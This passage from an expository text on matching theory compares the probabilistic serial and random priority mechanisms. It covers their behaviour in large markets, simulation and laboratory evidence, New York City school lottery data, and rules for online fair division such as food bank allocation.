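Metric distortion is useful when distances can be summed across people but the organiser cannot observe them, such as when assigning papers to reviewers with different areas of expertise. An organiser who knows the distances can minimise the total directly, as a school authority with pupils' addresses might. Metric distortion is the only one of the three measures that gives a clear reason to prefer RP to PS in the worst case, because the examples with identical rankings produce the same losses under both rules.

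## Limit theorems for large markets

The examples of a profitable lie under PS and of waste under RP had three or four agents. Both problems can become very small in a large market, such as a city's school system with thousands of students to place, but whether they do depends on what makes the market large.

The main limit theorems fix the number of item types and let the number of copies of each type grow. They therefore apply to school choice, which usually involves a few schools with many identical places each, but not to a university allocating a thousand different rooms. If ten schools have 100 places each, PS has only ten run-out times, and each depends on the choices of hundreds of students. With a thousand different rooms, there may be a thousand run-out times, and a handful of students may determine each one.

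The simplest case is a replicated market, which replaces each agent in a small market with q agents who have the same ranking, and each item with q copies. Under PS, q times as many agents eat from q times as many copies, so each type of item runs out at the same time as before and each agent's chance of getting it stays the same. Under RP, these chances do change with q. The effect of one agent misreporting their ranking also changes.

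### Why lying stops paying under PS

Kojima and Manea (2010) proved in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism* that if every type has enough copies, an agent with given utilities does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report. The number of copies needed depends on the agent's own utilities, but not on how many other agents there are or what they want. The agent's utilities matter because someone who is almost indifferent between two types loses little by first eating the one they like less.

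The reason is that one agent barely affects when a type runs out. Suppose a type has q copies and runs out before time 1. More than q agents must be eating it at the end, because q agents would need until time 1 to finish it. An agent who stays away for a time s leaves s units behind, which the others finish in less than s/q, so the agent gives up s units to make the item last only slightly longer.

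We can turn this into a bound for the kind of lie in the earlier example. An agent values a, b and c at 1, v and 0, and b would run out before a. If the agent eats b first, until it runs out at time s, they get s units of b in place of a, which lowers their utility by (1 − v)s. This makes a last longer, but by less than s/q. Because b runs out earlier, other agents start eating a sooner, which can only reduce this gain. The lie therefore cannot benefit the agent if q is at least 1/(1 − v). For an agent with v = 0.9, ten copies are enough, however many other agents there are.

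Fewer copies may do. In the earlier example, agent 1 gained by lying if v was greater than 3/4. If we replicate that market and let one agent with the same ranking tell the same lie, the threshold is 1 − 1/(4q):

| Copies of each item | The lie pays if v is greater than | Largest possible gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
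| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.001 |

An agent with v = 0.9 gains from this lie when there are one or two copies of each item, but not when there are three.

For any number of copies, an agent close enough to indifference may still have a reason to lie. But the share of such agents goes to zero as copies are added, and they have little to gain from lying. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, suggest giving participants advice based on such thresholds.

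### Why RP comes to resemble PS

In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, Che and Kojima (2010) proved that agents' chances of getting each type of item under RP and PS converge as the number of copies of each type grows. Their proof runs both rules over the same time interval, from 0 to 1. Under RP, each agent independently draws a lottery number in that interval and takes their favourite remaining item at that time, which is equivalent to drawing a random order.

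The two rules still look different to a student, who eats continuously under PS but takes a whole place at a single moment under RP. They differ much less in how quickly a school's places are taken. Suppose 30,000 students currently prefer one school to all the others with places left. In the next hundredth of the total time, they eat exactly 300 places under PS. Under RP, about 300 of them arrive and take one place each, typically give or take 17. With only 300 students, the average would be 3 and the typical deviation nearly 2, so chance would matter far more.

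As the market grows, the time at which each school fills up under RP therefore converges to the time at which it runs out under PS. Under RP, a student gets a place at a school if they arrive after every school they prefer is full but before this one is. Under PS, the student eats from the school during the same interval, so the length of that interval is their probability of getting a place there under both rules.

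#### A replicated example

Che and Kojima illustrate the convergence with a version of the earlier four-agent example that has only two types of item. There are q copies each of a and b, 2q agents who prefer a to b, and 2q agents who prefer b to a, so half of the agents get nothing. PS gives everyone a 1/2 chance of their favourite and no chance of their second choice.

Under RP, the first 2q agents to choose take all the items. If q + x of them prefer a, then x of these agents have to settle for b. In a random order, x is typically about √q/2, so the proportion of agents who get their second choice shrinks roughly as 1/√q:

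| Copies of each item | Chance of first choice under RP | Chance of second choice under RP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 43.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 46.9% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 49.7% | 0.3% |

Some waste always remains because agents can still trade their small chances of a second choice. Che and Kojima proved more generally that if RP is ordinally inefficient in the original market, it is ordinally inefficient in every replica. In a market with a continuum of agents, however, RP and PS give the same chances, so RP is ordinally efficient and PS is strategyproof. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility theorem therefore does not hold in this limit.

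The lottery numbers must be independent. If all q copies of an original agent shared one number, the large market would in effect repeat the small one, and the chance of a second choice would stay at 8.3% however large q became.

### When more copies are not enough

The number of copies of every type has to grow. If a and b still have one copy each while other types gain more, the four agents who want a and b have the same chances as in the smallest market. Che and Kojima regard this as a minor problem for overall welfare because those four agents become a tiny part of the market, though it may matter more to the agents.

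Uncertainty about which items will be popular causes a different kind of waste. Suppose there are four agents for every copy of a, and as many copies of b as of a. In half of all years, 60% of the agents prefer a, and in the other half 60% prefer b. Agents know their own ranking but not which kind of year it is. An agent who prefers a therefore thinks it 60% likely that most agents prefer a. Under PS, this agent has a 5/12 chance of getting a if most agents prefer a, and a 1/2 chance otherwise. Overall, the agent has a 45% chance of getting a and a 5% chance of getting b.

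The organiser could instead reserve each item for the agents who like it best. The same agent would then have a 5/12 chance of getting item a when it is popular and a 5/8 chance when it is not, or 50% overall. Before learning what kind of year it is, everyone would prefer this, and the improvement does not shrink as the market grows. But an agent who preferred b could get a 54% chance of a by lying, instead of a 50% chance of b by telling the truth, and would lie if they were almost indifferent between the two. Che and Kojima proved that, with this kind of uncertainty, no rule that treats equals equally is both strategyproof and ordinally efficient, even with a continuum of agents.

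When agents receive several items, the limit of RP depends on how the organiser runs it. If each agent takes all k items in a single turn, RP converges to a version of PS in which agents eat their k favourite available types at once, which can be wasteful even in the limit. If the organiser draws a new order for each of k rounds, RP converges to the version in which agents eat one item at a time until time k, which is ordinally efficient.

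### Many different items

Manea (2009) showed in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* that, with one copy of each item, the fraction of possible sets of rankings for which RP is ordinally efficient goes to zero as the number of agents and items grows. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability that RP is ordinally inefficient therefore approaches one. The same happens when some items are more popular than others, as long as the ratio between their popularities stays bounded.

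In the proof, Manea calls an item special if every Pareto efficient assignment gives it to someone who ranks it first. Suppose there are no special items. Then for each item x, some Pareto efficient assignment gives x to an agent who prefers another item y. RP can produce every Pareto efficient assignment, so this agent has a chance of getting x. In the earlier test for ordinal efficiency, an arrow therefore leads from x to y. An arrow leaves every item, so the arrows must form a cycle, and RP is ordinally inefficient.

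Special items are rare in large markets because many agents rank any given item highly but not first. Such an agent takes the item if earlier agents have taken everything the agent prefers to it but left the item itself. With many such agents, there is likely to be an order in which at least one of them takes the item.

Manea's result is compatible with convergence because it concerns whether there is any waste, however small. In the replicated example, RP is ordinally inefficient even with 1,000 copies of each item, although the chance of receiving a second choice is only 0.3%. Manea also studied markets with many copies of m equally plentiful types, each s times as popular as the next. As the market grows, RP is almost always ordinally inefficient if s is at most m − 2 and almost always efficient if s is greater than m − 1. With ten schools, RP would almost always be efficient if each school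 were more than nine times as popular as the next, which is implausible. Convergence nevertheless makes the waste small if each school has enough places.

This guarantee does not hold when items are unique. A market could consist of a thousand separate groups of four agents, where each group has the rankings from the original four-agent example and its own four items, which its members prefer to all others. Only the order of choosing within each group matters, so everyone still has a 5/12 chance of their first choice under RP and a 1/2 chance under PS. The waste per person is therefore the same with 4,000 agents as with four.

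By one worst-case measure, PS and RP converge in large problems even when every item is unique. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2015), in *Size versus fairness in the assignment problem*, count how many agents get an item they find acceptable. Suppose Ann accepts only a, while Bob accepts a or b but prefers a. Giving a to Ann and b to Bob would satisfy both. Under PS, each gets half of a and Bob then gets half of b, so on average only 1.5 agents get an acceptable item, or 75% of the maximum. In larger problems, the worst case for PS falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and no envy-free rule can guarantee more. RP's guarantee is slightly lower when at least four agents could be satisfied, but it approaches the same limit.

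### Why efficient and fair rules coincide

The convergence of RP and PS is an instance of a more general result. Liu and Pycia (2012) showed in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets* that if a substantial share of agents has each possible ranking as the market grows, all assignments that are nearly ordinally efficient and nearly sd-envy-free converge to PS.

The main idea is easiest to see when the allocation is exactly efficient and envy-free. Suppose agent i has a chance of item x. Since every ranking is present, some agent j ranks x first and otherwise agrees with i. The items that i likes at least as much as x are also j's top items, so i and j must have the same total chance of getting one of them, or one would envy the other. All of j's chance must come from x, because if j also had a chance of another of these items, which i prefers to x, j could trade it for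 some of i's chance of x and both would gain.

So i's chance of getting x or better equals j's chance of getting x. Everyone who ranks x first has the same chance of getting it, so all agents with a share of x have the same chance of getting x or better. No other agent can have a lower chance, because that agent would then envy those who rank x first. This is the ordinal fairness condition of Hashimoto and colleagues, which together with efficiency identifies PS.

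The requirement that every ranking be present matters even in large markets. In the earlier example with two different efficient and envy-free tables, nobody ranked the items b, a, c. Both tables remain efficient and envy-free however many times that market is replicated. A city's students might well cover all 120 possible rankings of five schools, but ten schools have more than 3.6 million.

Liu and Pycia's theorem about rules avoids this requirement. It shows that if no small group can substantially change anyone else's chances, all rules that are asymptotically efficient, asymptotically strategyproof and treat equals equally converge to the same assignment. When one report barely affects the market, an agent who copies another's ranking gets almost the same lottery as the other. If copying brings no gain, the agent has almost no reason for envy. This inference can fail in small groups,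 as it does for RP.

### City schools and unique items

For a city with a few schools and many places in each, these theorems give a designer little reason to prefer PS for its fairness or efficiency, or RP for its incentives. The designer can then choose on practical grounds. Che and Kojima note that RP is easier to explain and that participants can see how the lottery works, which may reassure parents who suspect hidden selection.

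The comparison should use the number of places in each school, since a market with many places in total can still include many small programmes. Manea warns that convergence is informative only when there are considerably more places per school than schools, and Che and Kojima's theorem does not specify how many places are enough. Not every reasonable lottery becomes efficient in a large city. Deferred acceptance can be wasteful even in the limit if each school draws its own random order of students.

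A larger market also does not help with improvements that cannot be identified from rankings alone. PS and RP still fail to produce the assignment that everyone would prefer, no matter how many times we replicate the earlier example of three agents with the same ranking but different utilities.

When items are unique, such as individual offices or rooms that students rank separately, a large number of participants is not evidence that RP is nearly efficient or that lying under PS is pointless. Treating similar rooms as copies would make the theorems more relevant only if the students are indifferent between them. If they care about the floor or the view, merging the rooms discards preferences that the organiser could have used.

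## Simulations, laboratory experiments and school data

The theorems do not establish what usually happens in practice. In nearly every group, someone may be able to gain by lying, though only very little, and people may not report their rankings as the theory assumes. Simulations can measure how often each problem arises, but only experiments and field data involve real people.

### Random rankings

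Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2017), in *Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms Under Various Preferences*, compared PS and RP for every combination of two to ten agents and two to ten items, with one copy of each item. They first treated all rankings as equally likely. With as many items as agents, they found:

| Agents and items | Both rules give the same table | PS dominates RP | Someone could gain by lying under PS | Agents who could envy another under RP |
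|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0% | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 21% | 3% | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 6% | 1% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 | 1% | 1% | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 73% |

PS dominates RP if every agent's lottery under PS is at least as good as under RP, and at least one agent's is better, as judged by stochastic dominance. The last two columns count agents who would gain by lying and agents who would prefer another agent's lottery, in each case for at least one set of utilities that fits the agent's ranking.

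These percentages are estimates. Hosseini and colleagues write that they covered every possible set of rankings at nearly all sizes, but eight agents and eight items allow about 7 × 10³⁶ sets, too many to check. Another version of the study, *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2018), describes 1,000 random sets for each size. The estimate of 24% for three agents and three items is close to the exact figure. That size allows only 216 sets, few enough to check by hand, and someone can gain by lying in 54 of them, or 25%.

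PS rarely dominates RP in the table because one agent doing worse under PS is enough to prevent it. In the three-agent worked example, PS gives A a better lottery than RP but gives B a worse one. To dominate RP with ten agents and ten items, PS has to do at least as well in 90 comparisons, since each agent has nine probabilities to compare, from that of getting their first choice to that of avoiding their last. With ten agents and two items there are only 20 comparisons, and PS dominated RP in 99% of cases. The share was 70% with three items, 46% with four and 17% with five.

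RP is inefficient if any assignment dominates it, even if the PS assignment does not. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that RP's inefficiency may matter little in practice when there are as many items as agents, because PS so rarely dominates it, but that rarity does not show that the inefficiency is unimportant.

When there were more items than agents, the simulations used a version of RP in which the first agent takes several items at once and leaves one for each of the others. With two agents and ten items, the first agent gets nine. PS increased total utility by nearly 90% in some of these cases, but largely because this version of RP is unusually unfair. The choice of RP version does not affect the results on lying under PS. In 49% of cases with five agents and ten items, some agent could get a strictly dominating lottery by lying. With two agents and ten items, this rose to 99%.

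An agent may be able to gain by lying even when PS and RP give the same table. Suppose agents 1 and 3 rank the items b, c, a and agent 2 ranks them c, a, b. If agent 1 falsely puts c first, their chances change as follows:

| Agent 1's report | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, under either rule | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Lie, under PS | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lie, under RP | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Under RP, the lie only replaces some of agent 1's chance of b with a chance of c, which they like less. Under PS, it also lowers their chance of getting a, their last choice. If b, c and a are worth 10, 9 and 0 to agent 1, lying under PS raises their expected utility from 6.5 to 7.

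### Different utilities and preferences

To find out how much such lies are worth, Hosseini and colleagues gave the agents utilities. In their linear model, each step down the ranking costs the same. In their exponential model, an item with x items ranked below it has utility

(1 − e^(−αx)) / α

They describe agents with a positive α as risk-averse and agents with a negative α as risk-seeking. In practice, α determines how far the favourite stands out from the other good items. If the best of three items is worth 1 and the worst 0, the middle item is worth:

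| α = −2 | α = −1 | Linear | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

In the earlier three-agent examples, lying helped an agent under PS only if the middle item was worth more than 3/4, and envy arose under RP at the same threshold. Of these five models, only the one with α = 2 has a middle item worth more than 3/4. The lie then raises the agent's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.79, a gain of 6%.

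The simulations show the same pattern. As agents become more risk-averse, they benefit from lying under PS more often and by more, and more agents are envious under RP. Total envy under RP remains small, but about a quarter of the agents bear more than half of it. When agents are strongly risk-seeking and there are at least as many agents as items, both problems nearly disappear.

Manipulation can therefore be possible in a high percentage of cases even when the gains are small. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, agents also had very little incentive to lie on average, even though the theoretical maximum gain is 50%.

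The two rules also produce similar total utility when there are as many items as agents. With linear utilities, PS was ahead by less than 1.5% at every size. Risk aversion narrowed the gap, and RP was sometimes ahead.

Real people's rankings tend to resemble one another, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the simulations with correlated preferences. A Mallows model starts with a reference ranking and multiplies the probability of any other ranking by a number φ for each pair of items it puts in the opposite order. For example, with three items and φ = 1/2, 38% of agents have the reference ranking and 5% have its exact reverse. Other simulations used a mixture of five reference rankings, or an urn model in which each ranking drawn is returned to the urn with an extra copy.

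The patterns remained the same, although lying became profitable somewhat less often when agents had similar preferences. The urn model adds little evidence about large problems, because ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings and an extra copy of one ranking makes almost no difference.

Hosseini and colleagues recommend RP if the designer doubts that agents will be sincere or expects them to be risk-averse. They consider PS attractive for its fairness and efficiency when agents are sincere.

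### Other rules

Lo and Wilson, in *Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms*, compared PS and RP with several less familiar rules. They assumed truthful reports and equal numbers of agents and items. They checked every case with three or four agents and drew 10,000 random sets of rankings for each of ten larger sizes, up to 50 agents. They measured welfare in Borda points, which fall by one with each step down an agent's ranking.

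PS had the best overall results for fairness and efficiency, and it gave the worst-off agent more points than any rival rule. But the total was higher under a rule based on Yankee Swap, a party game in which each player in turn takes an unclaimed present or steals one from another player. Lo and Wilson simulated the game with limits on stealing and then let the agents trade until no exchange could benefit everyone involved. With 50 agents, the total averaged more than 98% of the highest possible.

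A small example shows where the extra points come from. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Yankee Swap with trading gives b to agent 3 for certain, and agents 1 and 2 each have an even chance of a or c:

| | Agents 1 and 2, points each | Agent 3, points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | 2.17 | 2.33 | 6.67 |
| Yankee Swap with trading | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Agent 3 gains more than the other two lose. But agents 1 and 2 now have a 1/2 chance of getting their last choice, compared with 1/3 under PS.

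Agents can also gain by lying under this rule. If all three agents rank the items a, b, c, one who claims to rank b first gets it for certain. Lo and Wilson therefore recommend the rule mainly where strategic behaviour is unlikely and envy is not a major concern, as among software agents. The comparison also depends on the scoring. When only first choices counted, the Boston mechanism did better in the cases with three and four agents.

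### Behaviour in the laboratory

Simulated agents misreport their preferences only if they are programmed to. Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), in *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, tested how people behave. They gave subjects simple allocation problems under PS. The theory implied that subjects had a reason to misreport in some problems but not in others.

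Hugh-Jones and colleagues found that subjects rarely misreported their preferences when doing so was a Nash equilibrium, but misreported to a significant degree when it brought them no benefit. They conclude that it may be difficult to elicit people's true preferences with PS.

If people fail to notice a profitable lie, PS works from their true rankings and keeps its fairness and efficiency, but a needless lie can damage both. Suppose two agents have different favourites among two items, and one mistakenly ranks the other's favourite first. PS then gives each agent a 50% chance of each item, although both could have had their favourite for certain.

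A needless lie can also hurt only the liar, for example when three agents have the same ranking and one of them reports the second-best item as their favorite. The liar then has reason to envy the other two, even though the allocation is fair according to the reported rankings.

These results cast doubt on predictions that assume people calculate their best lie, including the equilibria studied by Aziz and colleagues. Computers may be better at calculating it. Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Mennle and others in which simple search methods found nearly optimal lies. But such a search requires some idea of what the other agents will report, which students in a housing draw may not have.

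People also make mistakes under other rules, and some misreport their preferences even when the rule is strategyproof. Chen and Sönmez found very high rates of truthful reporting under RP in a 2002 experiment. But in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found frequent misreporting under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for students, and under two rules that are not. Misreporting did not differ significantly between the three rules. Parents and students misreported at similar rates, so experiments with students may be a reasonable guide to how parents behave.

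A rule's simplicity may matter as well as its strategyproofness. In *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, subjects used either RP or top trading cycles, in which people start with randomly assigned items and exchange them in cycles. Both rules are strategyproof and in theory give the same probabilities, but more subjects followed the truthful strategy under RP, and RP had better results.

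Neither of these experiments tested PS, so they cannot show how much more often people would misreport under PS than under RP. The experiment on PS has the advantage that the researchers knew when misreporting would benefit a participant, which nobody can observe directly in a real school system. However, its problems were much simpler than choosing among a hundred schools, and families in a real system might also receive advice on how to fill in their lists.

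### New York City's school lottery

Pathak (2006), in *Lotteries in Student Assignment*, compared the rules using real rankings from New York City's high school admissions in 2003–04. The rankings came from a supplementary round for students who had no place after the main round. Schools did not rank students in this round, so it closely matched the basic allocation problem. Each of the 8,255 students could rank up to 12 of the 108 available programmes.

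Pathak calculated the PS probabilities from these rankings and estimated those for RP from a million random orders. He also simulated deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school. The expected numbers of students were:

| Result | PS | RP | Deferred acceptance with separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5,016 | 4,999 | 3,894 |
| Second choice | 1,502 | 1,489 | 1,887 |
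| Third to twelfth choice | 1,567 | 1,548 | 1,791 |
| No place | 171 | 219 | 682 |

For 50% of the students, the PS lottery stochastically dominated the RP lottery. The reverse was true for 6%, and neither lottery dominated for the other 44%. PS raised the chance of getting their first choice for 67.6% of the students and lowered it for 28.6%.

For most students, the differences were tiny. The totals in the table imply that PS raised the chance of a first choice by an average of 0.20 percentage points. Pathak's text gives a mean of 0.12 points and a median of 0.03. The difference was much larger for a few students. One student's chance of getting one of their two best choices rose by 16.6 points, although 90% of students gained at most 1.18 points by this measure.

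With a million random orders, the standard error of an estimated probability can still reach 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the median gain in first-choice chances. Pathak's count of students who do better or worse under PS may therefore include some errors. The totals are more reliable, since they hardly changed when he increased the number of orders from 250,000 to a million.

Half of the students preferred PS in this sense, while PS almost never dominated RP in the larger simulations with equal numbers of agents and items. The two results are compatible because Pathak counted individual students, whereas Hosseini and colleagues counted only cases in which nobody did worse under PS. By their criterion, PS did not dominate RP in New York either, since at least 495 students did worse. The small differences also fit the theory that the rules converge when there are many places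 of each kind. New York averaged 76 applicants per programme.

The main limitation is that students submitted these rankings for a round that used RP. Some might have reported differently under PS, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the city had switched. The lists may also not have been entirely truthful. About 38% of the students filled all 12 spaces, and some of them may have left out a popular programme to make room for a safer one. Students who had missed out in the main round may also have had different preferences from the city's other applicants.

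Pereyra (2025) reports that families in the housing-cooperative data mentioned earlier care especially about equality, and that the Rawlsian rule produced much more equal outcomes than either PS or the cooperatives' existing rule.

### Reasons to keep random priority

Pathak argued that New York's use of RP could be justified by the incentives it gives students. A switch to PS would have helped many students slightly, but the city would have had to weigh this against the losses of the 6% who were better off under RP. The switch would also have made it harder to tell families how to fill in their lists.

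School officials valued being able to give clear advice. The city's high school directory told students to rank programmes in order of their "true preferences", and the schools chancellor, Joel Klein, said the new admissions system was meant to reduce strategising by parents. Under PS, the city could still have said lying was unlikely to help at programmes with many places, but it could not have promised this to everyone.

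Even RP was difficult to explain. Some officials thought a single lottery was unfair because a student with a bad number would have low priority at every school. They wanted a separate draw at each school and doubted that parents would accept anything else. But in Pathak's simulation of deferred acceptance, separate draws reduced the number of students who got their first choice by about 1,100. Replacing RP with PS would have increased that number by only 17.

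The best argument for PS in New York was that it left 48 fewer students without a place, a drop of 22%. The city had to find a school for each unplaced student, so a difference that was negligible for most applicants could matter a great deal to those students.

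## What changes when items arrive one at a time

PS requires the organiser to have every ranking and every item at the start. A food bank has neither in advance. Donors bring food throughout the day, and staff have to send each delivery to a charity almost at once, before they know what else will arrive. Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues formalised this problem in *Online Fair Division* (2015) while helping Food Bank Australia run more efficiently.

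In the model, the n agents are a fixed group of charities, and m items arrive one at a time. When an item arrives, each charity reports how much it values the item. The organiser then permanently gives it to one charity before seeing the next item. Utilities are additive, and a charity can receive any number of items. Researchers call this online allocation, and they call the usual setting, where all the items are available from the start, offline.

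### Why the eating cannot start

Under PS, agents eat their best remaining item, so the charities would have to rank donations that nobody has seen. Even a correct guess at the rankings would not be enough, because an agent cannot eat today an item that arrives tomorrow. The time at which an item runs out also depends on what comes later. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2019), in *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities*, use an example with these utilities:

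| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 |

Offline, with both items available, agent 1 eats item 2 while agent 2 eats item 1, and each gets their favourite for certain. If item 1 is the only donation, both agents eat it from the start, and it runs out at time 1/2 instead of time 1. Agent 1's share of item 1 is therefore either zero or a half, depending on whether item 2 arrives, but the organiser has to give item 1 away before knowing whether it will.

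A limit of one item per agent makes the lottery difficult too. Suppose there are four agents and four items, and the organiser knows that everyone likes the first two items best. PS gives each agent a 1/4 chance of each of these. If two of the agents then prefer the third item to the fourth, and the other two prefer the fourth, PS gives each agent a 1/2 chance of the one they prefer. To produce these chances, the lottery must always give exactly one of the first two items to the pair who prefer the third.

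Offline, the organiser can use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to find such a lottery, but online they must draw two winners before knowing who will want the third item. Whichever two agents win, they may turn out to be the two who should have shared the third item, which must then go to someone who has no chance of it under PS.

### No online rule can match PS

Aleksandrov and Walsh proved that no online rule is always both envy-free in expectation and ex ante Pareto efficient. Their two-item example is enough to show this.

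When item 1 arrives, it may be the last, so each agent must have a 1/2 chance of getting it. Otherwise, the agent with the lower chance would envy the other's lottery. If item 2 then arrives, the organiser must also give each agent a 1/2 chance of getting it to avoid envy, because their chances of getting item 1 were equal. Each agent values their favourite item at 2 and the other at 1, so each expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5. Under PS offline, each would get their favourite, worth 2.

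The organiser could make the second draw depend on the first, for example by giving item 2 to whoever missed item 1. This does not help, because each agent's overall chance of item 2 is still 1/2, and expected utility depends only on the overall chances.

Knowing that exactly two items will arrive does not help either, because item 2 might be almost worthless. Suppose it is worth ε to both agents. It can then make up for only a tiny difference in the agents' chances of getting item 1, and agent 1's chance must lie between 1/2 − ε/2 and 1/2 + ε/4. The organiser has to choose that chance before learning ε, so only 1/2 is safe.

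The same example rules out ordinal efficiency. After the even split, agent 1 has a chance of item 1 but prefers item 2, and agent 2 has a chance of item 2 but prefers item 1. Both would be better off trading these chances, however strong or weak their preferences are. An online rule therefore cannot be both ordinally efficient and sd-envy-free, as PS is offline, even if we weaken sd-envy-freeness to envy-freeness in expectation.

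PS guarantees only ordinal efficiency, as *Constrained Serial Rule on the Full Preference Domain* (2020) states, although it is also ex ante Pareto efficient in the two-item example. Aleksandrov and Walsh's survey *Online Fair Division* (2020) overstates this guarantee when it contrasts this theorem with the offline case by describing PS as Pareto efficient ex ante. The contrast still holds, because an offline organiser who knows the utilities can get both properties by maximising the product of the agents' expected utilities.

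The loss can be much larger than in this example. Suppose there are ten agents and ten items, and each agent values a different item at 100 and the other nine at 1. Since every agent wants every item, a rule that is envy-free in expectation must give each agent the same chance of each item, by the argument above. Each agent then expects a value of (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, whereas each would get 100 under PS offline.

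### Eating one item at a time

The simplest online rule is LIKE. Each charity says whether it wants the arriving item, and the organiser gives it to one of those that do, chosen with equal chances. Aleksandrov and Walsh regard LIKE as the online analogue of PS. If q charities wanted the item and ate it at the same speed, with no other items available, each would eat 1/q of it, which is also its chance of receiving the item under LIKE.

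An agent has no reason to lie under LIKE, since a bid for one item doesn't affect who gets any other. LIKE is also envy-free in expectation, because all agents who want an item have the same chance of getting it. After the draw, however, envy can be arbitrarily large. If two charities want every item, one of them may win them all. With ten items, a given charity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting nothing.

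Aleksandrov, Aziz and their co-authors proved that LIKE achieves at least 1/n of the highest possible total utility, since every agent has at least a 1/n chance of getting each item they want. They proved the same bound for the utility of the worst-off agent. Suppose ten charities share 100 items, and one charity can use only the first ten while the others can use everything. LIKE gives that charity one item on average. If all the items were available at the start, Katta and Sethuraman's version of PS for rankings with ties would give every charity ten, because the other nine could eat only the last 90 items.

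#### Why LIKE is hard to improve on

Aleksandrov and Walsh proved that every strategyproof rule that is envy-free in expectation gives the same probabilities as LIKE, provided it never gives an item to someone who does not want it when somebody else does.

When items arrive one at a time, a strategyproof mechanism can let an agent's chance of getting an item depend on whether they want it, but not on how much, since otherwise agents would exaggerate. The chance also cannot depend on the agent's earlier bids, since otherwise agents would distort those bids to do better later.

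Now suppose the rule has matched LIKE so far, and agents 1 and 2 both want the next item. Because of earlier items that agent 2 did not want, agent 1 may value their own expected bundle more than agent 2's, say by 3. If the rule gives agent 1 a 40% chance of the new item and agent 2 a 60% chance, agent 1 will envy agent 2 whenever the item is worth more than 15 to agent 1, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. The rule cannot prevent this by raising agent 1's chance when the item is worth that much, since the chance is not allowed to depend on how much agent 1 wants the item. The two chances must therefore be equal.

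The organiser has more freedom if the mechanism doesn't have to be strategyproof. For example, if only agent 1 wants the first item and both agents want the second equally, the organiser could give the first to agent 1 and the second to agent 2 without causing envy. But if every agent has some use for every item, any mechanism that is envy-free in expectation must allocate the items with the same probabilities as LIKE.

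The conflict between envy-freeness and efficiency disappears when all utilities are 0 or 1. Every item that goes to someone who wants it then adds exactly 1 to total utility, so no other allocation can help one agent without hurting another. LIKE is therefore efficient both before and after the draw, but the example with 100 items shows that it can be much less equal than eating offline.

### Other online rules

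An organiser can change which agents are eligible for each item. Three variants of LIKE do this in different ways:

- *Balanced Like* chooses among the agents who want the item and have received the fewest items so far.
- *Maximum Like* chooses among the agents who report the highest value for the item.
- *Online Random Priority* puts the agents in a random order at the beginning and gives each item to the first agent in that order who wants it.

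The table gives each rule's results in the two-item example, with agent 1's utility listed first, and then the properties the rule has for all additive utilities. The last three columns assume truthful reports.

| Rule | Results in the example | Strategyproof | Envy-free in expectation | Efficient ex ante | Efficient ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIKE | (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) or (2, 2) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
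| Balanced Like | (1, 1) or (2, 2) | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum Like | (2, 2) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online Random Priority | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The possible results in each row are equally likely, so every rule except Maximum Like gives each agent 1.5 on average. The impossibility proof shows that any envy-free rule must give this average.

#### Balanced Like

Balanced Like avoids the most unequal results, but it lets an agent gain by turning an item down. In the example, agent 1 can pretend not to want item 1. Agent 2 then gets it, and agent 1 has priority for item 2, which is worth 2. This lie also happens to help agent 2, who gets their favourite too. Such lies can help the liar even with 0/1 utilities. Suppose agent 1 wants items a, b and c, agent 2 wants a and c, and agent 3 wants only b. By declining a, agent 1 raises their expected number of items from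 9/8 to 5/4.

To exploit this, a charity would need to know which items were coming. Aleksandrov and Walsh define a weaker property, online strategyproofness, under which an agent cannot gain by lying about the current item if no more items follow. Balanced Like has this property. They also report in their survey that finding the best bids is computationally intractable in general, even for an agent who knows all the future items.

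With 0/1 utilities, Balanced Like is envy-free in expectation, and nobody ever envies another agent by more than one item. This makes it more attractive than Like for a food bank whose charities either can or cannot use a product. With general utilities, Balanced Like can be very unfair. Suppose agent 1 has no use for the first item and values the second at 10, while agent 2 values them at 1 and 9. Agent 2 gets the first item, so the second goes to agent 1, who has nothing yet.

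#### Maximum Like and Online Random Priority

Maximum Like gives the best result in the example, but only if the agents are honest. Agent 1 can get both items by claiming to value item 1 at 3. The rule is also unfair when one agent values every item more than the others do, since that agent receives everything.

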